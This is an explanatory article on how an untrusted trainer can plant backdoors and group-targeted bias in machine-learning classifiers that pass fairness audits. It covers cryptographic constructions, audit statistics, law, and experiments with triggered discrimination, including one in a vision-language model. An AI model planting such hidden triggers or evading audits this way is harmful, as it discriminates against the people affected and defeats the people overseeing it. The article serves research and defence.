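# Undetectable bias from untrusted model training: how discrimination could be planted in a model that passes fairness audits

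## Outsourced training, fairness audits and backdoors

Undetectable bias from untrusted training is a risk when one party trains a machine-learning model and another uses it to make decisions about people. The trainer could plant discrimination against some group and hide it well enough for the model to pass the user's fairness tests. Research on this risk draws on computer security, which studies backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only on certain inputs), and on algorithmic fairness, which measures whether a model treats groups of people differently. Much of the present concern stems from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), who proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will detect.

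### A bank that outsources its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank lacks the computing power and expertise to train the model, so it hires an outside firm. This firm, the trainer, may be malicious. The bank is the deployer, which uses the finished model to decide on applications. An auditor, who may work for the bank, a consultancy or a public authority, tests the model or its decisions for discrimination. Applicants see little more than the decision on their own application.

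The bank can partly protect itself by keeping back past applications whose outcomes it knows, running the delivered classifier on them and counting the mistakes. This check makes it hard for the trainer to lie about accuracy. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the bank learns little about how the classifier handles rare inputs by testing a random sample of ordinary applications. A fairness audit that relies on sampling has the same limitation, and how much it misses depends on what the auditor measures and on how many cases.

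### Measuring unequal treatment

Write $h(x)=1$ when the classifier approves application $x$ and $h(x)=0$ when it refuses, and let $A$ record which of two groups an applicant belongs to. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

$$d(h) = P(h(X)=1 \mid A=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid A=0)$$

These are rates in the whole population of applicants, which nobody observes in full. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe the usual procedure. The auditor runs the model on a finite audit set $S$, subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's to get an estimate $d_S$, and passes the model if $|d_S| \le \varepsilon$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a policy choice.

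Equal approval rates can go together with very unequal quality of decision. If $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay and $Y=0$ for one who would not, the accuracy gap is

$$a(h) = P(h(X)=Y \mid A=1) - P(h(X)=Y \mid A=0)$$

Suppose that 60% of each group would repay a loan and that the classifier approves 60% of each group. In one group it wrongly refuses 5% of applicants and wrongly approves another 5%, while in the other group both figures are 15%. The parity gap is zero, but the classifier is 90% accurate for the first group and 70% accurate for the second, where it refuses three times the share of creditworthy applicants. The accuracy gap is harder to measure in practice, because the bank learns whether applicants would repay only if it approves them.

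The four-fifths ratio divides the lower approval rate by the higher. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the two rates,

$$r = \frac{\min(p_0,\,p_1)}{\max(p_0,\,p_1)}$$

The 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. A model can fail this test with a smaller parity gap than one that passes. Approval rates of 60% and 50% pass with a gap of ten points because their ratio is 0.83, while rates of 10% and 7% fail with a gap of only three points because their ratio is 0.7.

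### What a test-set audit can resolve

A test-set audit runs the model on a prepared set of cases. Suppose the auditor prepares 1,000 applications from each group, and the classifier approves about 600 in each. The measured gap is close to zero, but a fresh draw of 2,000 applications would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

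or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side, so a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of about four points in either direction. If the true gap were six points, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant difference a little under four times in five. If it were two points, the audit would find one only about 15% of the time.

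Testing more applications reduces the standard error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 applications per group halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one percentage point, the auditor would need about 38,000 applications per group. The size of the smaller group matters most. With 100 applications from one group and 1,000 from the other, the standard error rises to 5.1 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from the smaller group.

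However, 2,000 test cases are ample to show that gross discrimination exists. If the classifier approves 60% of the favoured group and 48% of the other group, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. That 12-point gap is more than five standard errors from zero.

A rule that applies only to unusual applications is much harder to detect. Suppose the classifier refuses every member of one group whose application contains a feature found in one application in 10,000. A test set with 1,000 applications from that group has about a 10% chance of including such a case. Even if it does, the auditor sees one refusal among about 400, which changes the group's approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. While the feature is this rare, the rule also harms very few people. It could harm many more if the feature becomes common among real applicants after the test, and the natural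 way to check for that is to audit the records of decisions real people received.

### Access to the model

The calculation above needs only the classifier's outputs. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs has black-box access. Godinot and colleagues treat this as normal for an outside audit, since the auditor often cannot see the model, its training data, its code or its documentation. An auditor with white-box access has a complete description of the model, including all its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

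An auditor can also have intermediate levels of access to a model, which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) rank in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* At the lowest level, the auditor sees the yes-or-no output. The next level adds the raw score behind it, then the activity of the network's last hidden layer, and so on back to the first. To measure how much each level helps, they trained 1,650 small classifiers with known parity gaps on synthetic data. They then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

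That result is unsurprising, because the parity gap is an average over outputs, and knowing the weights adds little to a good sample of them. But it should not reassure the bank much. The classifiers took only five input features, and Goyal and colleagues had not tried to hide anything in them. They measured a gap that ordinary inputs reveal. Detecting hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs do not trigger is a separate problem, and the reasons for white-box access there are different.

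Cryptographic work on backdoors also uses the terms "black-box" and "white-box", to describe how strong a guarantee of undetectability is. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for what the person looking for the backdoor can see, and warn that other security papers often use them for what the attacker can do. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if no feasible test can distinguish them even with access to all the weights.

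### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only on certain inputs. The feature or small change in an input that sets it off is called the trigger. For example, a classifier might sort photographs of birds and aeroplanes correctly, except that it labels any photograph with a small blue square in one corner "bird". Here the blue square is the trigger, and a photograph without it is a clean input. The classifier performs as well on clean inputs as one without a backdoor, so a tester who doesn't know about the blue square and uses only ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong.

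Anyone who learned about the blue square could exploit it, but the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe require a secret key. Each consists of two algorithms. The first trains the model and generates the key. The second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The alteration can differ from one input to the next, so testers have no single mark to search for.

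In the bank example, the malicious trainer uses the key to sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which minor details of an application to change so that the bank is certain to approve the loan. The scheme cheats the bank and favours paying customers, whatever group they belong to. The trigger in a group-conditional backdoor would instead change decisions only for one target group.

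Inputs that trigger such a backdoor must be rare in ordinary data. If they were common among the bank's usual applications, the classifier would perform worse on the held-back sample and the bank would notice. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require that backdoored inputs make up a vanishingly small share of the distribution on which the model is trained and tested, so the 2,000 test applications were unlikely to contain any.

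### Planted bias and accidental bias

Most of the discrimination that auditors look for arises unintentionally in training. A classifier trained on past lending decisions can learn the prejudices of the loan officers who made them. It can also use address as a proxy for ethnicity, or make more mistakes about a group that appears only rarely in the training data. This kind of bias usually affects ordinary inputs, and nobody has designed it to avoid the auditor's sample, so a test-set audit with enough cases will measure it.

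Planted bias can be just as visible to an audit as bias from the data. To give their classifiers a wide range of parity gaps, Goyal and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised the gap in some models and rewarded it in others. If a trainer rewarded the gap in the bank's model, the audit would detect the resulting bias. But it could not show whether the bias was planted or came from the data, so a trainer confronted with a gap of eight points could blame the bank's records.

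So an audit can still catch deliberate discrimination. The discrimination is harder to find when the trainer uses a trigger to confine the harm to inputs that the auditor is unlikely to try.

### What the law asks of audits

New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits, but it covers only hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to the bank's loans. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public.

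According to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The impact ratio is a category's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured category, the same calculation as the four-fifths ratio. The law sets no passing threshold and does not require the employer to take any particular action if the results are poor, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

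By default, the audit must use historical data, meaning data from the tool's use on real candidates, so it is an audit of decision records. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. DCWP has not set a standard of significance or any requirements for the test data. The auditor may also exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact-ratio calculation. For a small target group, the published summary might therefore give only the number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate, without a ratio comparing them with another group.

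The European Union's AI Act covers the bank. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on the Act, lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages among the uses the Act classifies as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date. A private bank whose classifier is in service by that date will have to meet the duties only if the classifier's design changes significantly afterwards.

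Once the duties apply, the European Commission's *Article 10* will require those responsible for a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article specifies no metric or threshold. It also offers limited protection against a trainer who leaves the data alone and tampers with another part of training.

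A related provision, the new Article 4a, is already in force. Since 27 July 2026 it has allowed providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where bias detection strictly requires it. Without such permission, an auditor may be unable to sort applicants into groups. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For the loan classifier, that could be the trainer or the bank. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for credit scoring, under which the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. So either the trainer, which may have planted the bias, checks its own work, or the bank must vouch for a model it may be unable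 to inspect properly.

The Act's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be able to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does or how well it works. A trainer under contract to the bank hardly fits that description. A further sentence calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning (manipulation of the training data), model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components) and "model flaws". That sentence does not specify who does the tampering, so a bank worried about its own trainer would have to rely mainly on it.

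## The case that a trainer can plant bias no test will find

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that testing the delivered model harder will not help a bank that distrusts its trainer. They conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", and that whenever an untrusted party has trained a classifier, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed".

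Or Zamir, one of the paper's four authors, went further in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022). He said the work had shown that someone could deliberately build "completely undetectable" bias into a model, which people had not thought possible. He called it "inherently dangerous" to let somebody else train a network and then use it as received.

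The paper's theorems concern decisions on single inputs, and its definitions do not mention groups of people. Zamir's remark about bias is therefore an inference from the theorems, and how far it holds depends on what they guarantee.

### The definition of an undetectable backdoor

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples from a data distribution $D$, such as past loan applications with their outcomes, and returns a classifier $h$. Goldwasser and colleagues write a refusal as $-1$ instead of 0, so that changing the sign of the output reverses the decision.

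The backdoor's two algorithms are Backdoor and Activate. The malicious trainer runs Backdoor in place of Train, and gets a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key, $bk$. Activate takes an ordinary input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The number $\gamma$ limits the size of the alteration. In the bank's case, the alteration can turn an approval into a refusal or a refusal into an approval.

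Undetectability is a separate requirement. Let $A$ be any test that examines a classifier and outputs 1 or 0, for instance 1 for "suspicious" and 0 for "clean". The test must be feasible, which here means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a number $n$, the security parameter. This number works rather like the length of a password, in that a larger $n$ makes the backdoor harder to find. The backdoor is undetectable if every feasible test satisfies

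$$\bigl|\,P(A(h)=1) - P(A(\tilde h)=1)\,\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The right-hand side is negligible, meaning that as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/n$, $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and every other inverse polynomial. The black-box and white-box versions of the definition differ only in what $A$ can access. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for testers who see only averages over the data, such as an error rate. Someone who reads a published audit summary is in roughly this position.

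A fairness audit is a feasible test, although Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss such audits. Let $A$ run the bank's 2,000 test applications, compute the demographic parity gap and output 1 if the gap is within the auditor's tolerance. The inequality then applies to the audit, so as long as nobody used the key to prepare the test applications, the backdoored classifier passes with almost exactly the same probability as an honest one. The same holds for the accuracy gap, the four-fifths ratio and any feasible audit invented later, because the definition covers all feasible tests. Earlier research on backdoors offered no such assurance. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a cat-and-mouse game, in which one research group publishes a backdoor that existing detectors miss and another publishes a better detector.

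However, the guarantee only compares the backdoored classifier with an honestly trained one, so the backdoor hides the trainer's tampering but not bias that comes from the data. If honest training on the bank's data would produce a 12-point gap between groups, the backdoored classifier will show that gap too and fail the same audit.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

The paper's most general construction uses digital signatures. The signer has a secret signing key for computing a signature on any message, and a public verification key that anybody can use to check that a signature is valid. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages they chose. A phone relies on this when it checks that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

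Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can use such a scheme to backdoor any classifier at all. The backdoored model contains the honest classifier $h$ and a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the decision the key holder wants} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

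The signing key serves as the backdoor key, and the trainer keeps it. The model contains only the verification key.

To catch the trainer by querying the model, an auditor must find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. Every such input carries a valid signature, so an auditor with a feasible way to find one could use the same method to forge signatures. No auditor has such a method if the signature scheme is secure.

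An auditor is also very unlikely to hit the trigger by chance. In a simpler version of the construction, which replaces the signature with a checksum, any given input passes the check by accident with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n=100$, this is far rarer than a rule that affects one application in 10,000, and an auditor who ran a billion billion test applications would have less than one chance in a trillion of hitting the trigger.

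Having all the weights does not make it easier to find such an input, since the weights reveal only the verification key. They may well reveal that the model has a backdoor, though. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking component, and TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that an engineer who looked closely at the architecture could spot it. The construction is therefore black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. Black-box undetectability is enough against most outside auditors, because they can usually only query the model.

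The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, because a computer finds the product instantly but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from it. Cryptographers proved around 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a secure digital signature scheme. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they did not, every digital signature in use would be open to forgery.

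Input length is a more practical limit. The theorem requires inputs longer than the signature, which is several hundred bits in common schemes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer might alter the last few bits of the requested loan amount, but an amount of up to a million dollars, in whole dollars, takes only 20 bits. If the trigger had to fit in those bits, an auditor could try every possible amount on one application and look for a decision out of line with those for nearby amounts. Photographs, scanned documents and long transaction histories have ample room for a signature. A form with five short fields probably does not, unless the key holder rewrites much of it, so the theorem applies rather poorly to the bank example, even though the example illustrates the threat well.

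### Backdoors that inspection of the weights does not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues also give two constructions that are white-box undetectable. Both apply to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never change during training.

One of these methods, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. It produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\phi_i(x)\right), \qquad \phi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)$$

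Here $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the input's entries weighted by those numbers, and $b_i$ is a random shift. The function sgn returns $1$ for a positive number and $-1$ for a negative one. Only the output weights $w_i$ depend on the training data.

The malicious trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. In place of truly random $g_i$, the trainer uses numbers that look normally distributed but share a hidden regularity, which the key records. With the key, its holder can alter any input $x$ into a nearby $x'$ for which

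$$\phi_i(x') \approx -\phi_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i$$

All the terms in the sum then change sign, which reverses the decision unless the application was almost exactly on the borderline. This works with any output weights, even those produced by a training method designed to make the classifier robust.

Here too, the proof that nobody can detect the tampering shows that a detector could be used to solve a hard problem. Suppose someone had a feasible test that told backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Given a batch of numbers of unknown origin, they could build a classifier from it, run the test and learn whether the numbers were random or contained the hidden regularity. Telling the two apart is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Joan Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice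 problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one of these problems is to estimate the distance between the grid's closest points. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in high dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on its being hard. Anyone who could detect this backdoor in general could therefore break that encryption.

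Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with ordinary numerical software and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in statistical tests. Their result is weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, since a better test might find a difference, but it suggests that a trainer would not need specialised cryptographic tools.

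The other white-box construction uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here too the trainer tampers only with the random hidden weights, making them vary slightly more in one secret direction than they should. Detecting this would mean solving the planted clique problem. In that problem, each pair of people in a network of $n$ are friends with probability one half, but someone may have secretly made $k$ of them all friends with one another. Nobody knows a feasible way to tell whether this has been done if $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

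The ReLU result is the more limited of the two. Training does little more than set a threshold on the average output of the hidden units. The proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch, covers changing a decision from negative to positive but not the reverse. In the bank's classifier, the key could turn refusals into approvals. If a positive output instead meant "likely to default", the same change would produce refusals.

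These two results undermine precautions that might seem sufficient. Even if the bank supplied the data, prescribed the training algorithm and demanded a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran it correctly, a trainer who chose the random numbers could still plant the backdoor. Examining the training data for bias, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would not help either, because the trainer would not have altered the data.

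But the white-box proofs cover only two simple training methods. In most neural networks the random numbers are only a starting point, and training then changes all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, although other researchers have since extended the idea to deeper networks. Their statement that detecting backdoors is impossible is broader than their theorems. The result holds for every training algorithm when auditors can only query the model, but for just these two when auditors can read the weights. It also does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that planting one by corrupting the training data would probably leave statistical traces.

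### Who can reproduce the trigger

A trainer who sells altered applications risks having customers learn to make their own. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing inputs altered to trigger it does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones, even if that person chose which inputs to have altered.

The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable because each triggered input contains a signature, and old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones. The paper calls the backdoor in random Fourier features "highly replicable" because the alteration is the same for every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract one version from the other to find the key. The ReLU construction has the same weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

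| Construction | Models it applies to | Access at which it stays undetectable | Assumption | Non-replicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine units | White-box | Lattice problems are hard | No |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | White-box | Planted clique is hard | No |

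The difference would matter to an investigator if an employee of the trainer leaked one application in its original and altered forms. If the backdoor were replicable, the investigator could make the same alteration to a hundred other applications and show from the reversed decisions that the classifier had a general weakness. If it were signature-based, the investigator would have only the leaked pair as evidence, with no way to produce another.

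### From selling approvals to discriminating

In the paper's example of corruption, customers pay the trainer to have their loans approved. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a variation in which the developer sells the key itself to the highest bidder. Whoever holds the key decides which applicants benefit, and could use that power to discriminate.

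Suppose the key holder offers the service only to members of one ethnic group. The classifier approves 60% of applicants in each group. If a tenth of the refused applicants in the favoured group use the service, that group's approval rate rises to 64%, while the other group's stays at 60%. A test-set audit would still measure a gap close to zero, because the auditor's applications contain no triggers. This case needs no new theorem, because the classifier is the same as in the paper's example and the discrimination comes entirely from whom the key holder serves.

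The definition covers triggered refusals, since Activate can reverse an approval, but they require more of the attacker. Applicants will not alter their own applications to be refused, so somebody with the key would have to alter the target group's applications before they reach the classifier. A broker who fills in the forms could do it, and so could a supplier whose software converts the forms into numbers. The theorems assume that the key holder can change the input, but don't establish how. A dishonest broker could also harm applicants by, for example, understating their income, but a change that triggers the backdoor can look meaningless to anyone who checks the form.

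Collins and colleagues note that a signature-based backdoor can carry an arbitrary decision rule, so a trainer could also build a group-conditional backdoor, which would respond to a valid signature only when the application comes from the target group. Goldwasser and colleagues do not consider this case, but their argument applies directly, because the backdoored and honest models would still differ only on inputs with a valid signature. The random Fourier features construction is less flexible. Its key reverses decisions for applicants from any group, so the key holder would have to choose which applicants to use it on.

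A more damaging kind of backdoor would use a trigger that members of the target group already have, such as a common surname or a postcode, so nobody would need to tamper with any application. The theorems do not cover this kind, though it is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a model is "biased". Ordinary applications would set off the trigger, so the classifier would treat them differently than an honestly trained one would, and an auditor with enough cases could measure the difference.

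Zamir's remark therefore holds only on a narrow reading. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a key holder can reverse individual decisions through a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal beforehand. One can easily infer that a key holder could use this power for or against a group, but it does not follow that a model could refuse a whole group's ordinary applications and remain undetectable. Shafi Goldwasser's later account stays close to what the paper proved. The summary of her talk in the OpenAI Forum's *On Trust* (2024) describes how slight changes to an input can reverse a loan decision, and how standard audits often fail to find the backdoor responsible.

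### Whether the key gives its holder any advantage

Many classifiers have weaknesses that nobody planted. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, and people can often find such alterations without any key. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoors are different, because only someone with the key can exploit them.

This is wrong for the lattice-based construction, which uses random Fourier features. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can achieve with the best that a feasible attacker can achieve without the key. A strength above 1 means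 that the key confers some power. They put the strength of this construction below 1, and note that the 2022 paper had not analysed the question.

The objection does not affect the proof of undetectability, since no feasible test can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. But the keyless attack is itself a feasible test. If it succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored classifiers, it would reveal the backdoor and contradict the theorem, so it must also work on honestly trained classifiers of this type. A bank that used one would be vulnerable to anyone who knew the attack, whoever had trained the model. A malicious trainer would gain nothing by tampering with the random numbers, and others could offer the same profile-cleaning service.

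Vinod Vaikuntanathan, another co-author of the 2022 paper, has accepted the point. In his lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, he adds to the definition the condition that changing the model's decisions should be hard without the key. He lists as an open question whether white-box undetectable backdoors for classification models exist under this stricter definition, and thanks Christ and Gunn for raising it. The question also covers the ReLU construction, although Bogdanov and colleagues report an attack only on the lattice-based one.

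The signature-based backdoor withstands this objection better, and Vaikuntanathan's slides still present it as the standard black-box example. Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the backdoored model departs from the honest one. They may still find ordinary adversarial examples, but those would fool the honest model too. If the honest model has none that anyone can feasibly find, only the key holder can manipulate the backdoored model's decisions. The threat therefore remains for a bank whose auditors can only query the model.

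Evidence that bias can be hidden from auditors who can read the weights now has to come from other constructions. Bogdanov and colleagues designed one for a class of deeper networks. Only someone with its key can make the network give nearly the same output for two very different inputs, but that is different from reversing a loan decision.

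## Experiments with backdoors that harm only one group

A malicious trainer may not need cryptography to hide discrimination. Two research teams have trained ordinary neural networks that treat groups about equally on clean inputs but discriminate against one group when a trigger is present, which both teams argue is enough to pass a fairness audit. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) did this with image classifiers, and *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) extended the method to text. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) studied models that take both images and text, and reported that such a backdoor can survive further training by the model's new owner.

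None of these backdoors has been proved undetectable, so when a test misses one, that shows only that this test failed on this model. The triggers also involve no secret key. But the experiments do test whether a model can learn to tie hidden behaviour to a group of people, which can only be inferred from the theorems.

### The aim of a group-conditional backdoor

Luo and Shu write $\Phi(D)$ for the size of the accuracy gap between the target group and everyone else on a set of test cases $D$, and $\tau(D)$ for the same cases with the trigger added. The attacker wants

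$$\Phi(D) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\tau(D)) \gg 0$$

The attacker also wants the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, and the trigger to have little effect on people outside the target group. For example, a loan classifier might be 90% accurate on clean applications for both the target group and everyone else. When the trigger is present, it might be 35% accurate for the target group and 88% accurate for everyone else. The accuracy gap between the groups would be zero on clean applications and 53 percentage points on triggered ones.

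The formula concerns accuracy, so a model can satisfy it and still approve the two groups at very different rates. All three studies report mainly accuracy gaps. An auditor who measures demographic parity would be testing something the attacker may not have tried to control.

### Why an ordinary backdoor treats groups alike

An ordinary backdoor harms everyone. During training, the model learns to link the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer. That link is easy to learn and works on every input, so the model doesn't need to use the group as well. In a test on online comments, Xue and colleagues found that a standard text backdoor produced the attacker's answer for 98.1% of triggered comments about the target group and 97.9% of the others. The resulting accuracy gap was tiny, reported as 0.42 points in their results and below 0.2 points elsewhere in the paper.

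Planting the backdoor only in the target group's training examples does not confine the harm to that group. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces, the trigger worked on 99.6% of the target group and 98.9% of everyone else, because the model had learned to respond to the trigger regardless of group. A group-conditional backdoor has to make the model's output depend on both the trigger and the group. This is harder, and in every experiment so far some of the harm has reached people outside the target group.

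Ordinary backdoors can affect groups somewhat unequally. *FIDA* (2026) reports a backdoor in face-recognition models whose effectiveness was "not completely uniform" across five racial groups. Some of its triggers resemble people's natural features, so the backdoor could harm some groups more than others, but the study did not measure how often such features activate it by accident.

### Earlier attacks on fairness

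Researchers had earlier attacked fairness by poisoning training data without using a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) experimented with the records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, a dataset often used to study bias in predictions of reoffending. Their attacker added false records that biased the model against one group. These records widened the gap between groups and had a more modest effect on overall accuracy. An audit using ordinary test data would find the wider gap, because it appeared even on data the attacker had not altered.

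Later work produced much larger gaps that were just as visible. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tested an attack on three data sets. One contained German credit records, and the test on it is the closest of these experiments to the bank's case. For one common type of model, the attack raised the demographic parity gap between men and women by 78 percentage points and cut accuracy by 24 points. The attacker in that test could add as many false records as there were genuine ones. A bank that tested the model on past applications it had held back would notice the loss of accuracy, and any fairness audit would reveal the gap. Chan and Tong acknowledge that the attack stays hidden only if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group.

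Some of this research uses "undetectable" in a much weaker sense than cryptographers do. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) apply it to chest X-ray models that miss pneumonia more often in one group of patients. They mean that the model's overall performance hardly changes. Anyone who counted missed diagnoses separately for each group would see the bias, and that is how the researchers measured it.

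Their results also show how such a count can fail. They had too few patients over 80 to report results for that group. When they took models biased against patients under 20 and retested them on two other X-ray collections, the bias no longer showed up, because those collections contained no paediatric patients.

A trigger removes the attacker's main difficulty, because the model can behave well on the auditor's data. *Un-Fair Trojan* (2022) was an early attempt at such an attack on federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Zheng and colleagues note that the attack had only a limited effect on image recognition.

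### Image and text classifiers with group-conditional backdoors

Zheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who can tamper with a small part of the training data but neither knows the victim's model nor controls its training. The bank's trainer would have far more power. They targeted patients under 20 in one collection of skin photographs, patients with dark skin in another, and women in a collection of face photographs. The backdoor was meant to make the model falsely diagnose the patients with cancer and place the women in the youngest age bracket.

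Across six combinations of data and model, the trigger produced the attacker's answer for 89% to 98% of the target group and for 4% to 22% of everyone else. On triggered images, the accuracy gap between the groups was 50 to 66 points. On clean images, the backdoored classifiers lost at most about one point of accuracy, and the gap stayed within two points of that in an honestly trained model.

However, a backdoored model's clean gap can be close to the honest model's and still be large. For faces, the honest and backdoored classifiers both had gaps of about one point. For the skin collection divided by age, the gap was 13.1 points in one honest classifier and 13.7 points in its backdoored counterpart. An auditor who tolerated a gap of up to ten points would reject both.

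Xue and colleagues assumed the same kind of attacker and used three sets of texts. In one, the model had to label online comments as toxic or harmless, and the backdoor made it pass toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless. The other two involved judging the sentiment of short texts and sorting news by topic. The researchers reported that, on average, the trigger worked on 88.7% of the target group and the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean texts by 1.2 points. With the trigger present, the gap between the target group and others ranged from 43 to 79 points.

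They also ran an older poisoning attack, which has no trigger, on the same comments. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 71% and left a gap of 76 points between groups on clean comments. The group-conditional backdoor left a gap of 3.2 points on clean comments, compared with 2.7 points for an honestly trained classifier. This is good evidence that the trigger hides the discrimination from a test-set audit.

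### A backdoor that survives further training

Organisations often download a published model and train it further on their own data. This gives them some accidental protection, because new training tends to overwrite old behaviour, including backdoors. Luo and Shu aimed to build a group-conditional backdoor that would survive further training.

In Luo and Shu's scenario, the attacker fully controls the original training and then publishes the model. A hospital, for instance, might download it and train it in two further rounds. The attacker cannot see the hospital's data or choose its training method, but can guess roughly what kind of data it will use. Luo and Shu designed the backdoor to depend on general features that later training is unlikely to change, and tested it in advance against simulated updates.

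The main experiment used LLaVA, an openly available image-and-text model with 7 billion parameters, and HAM10000, a public collection of photographs of skin lesions. The attacker targeted women with a trigger meant to make the model answer "melanoma". When the attacker released the model, it correctly classified 11% of the triggered images of women and 60% of those of men, a gap of 49 points. The trigger also harmed men at this stage, lowering the model's accuracy on their images from 76% to 60%.

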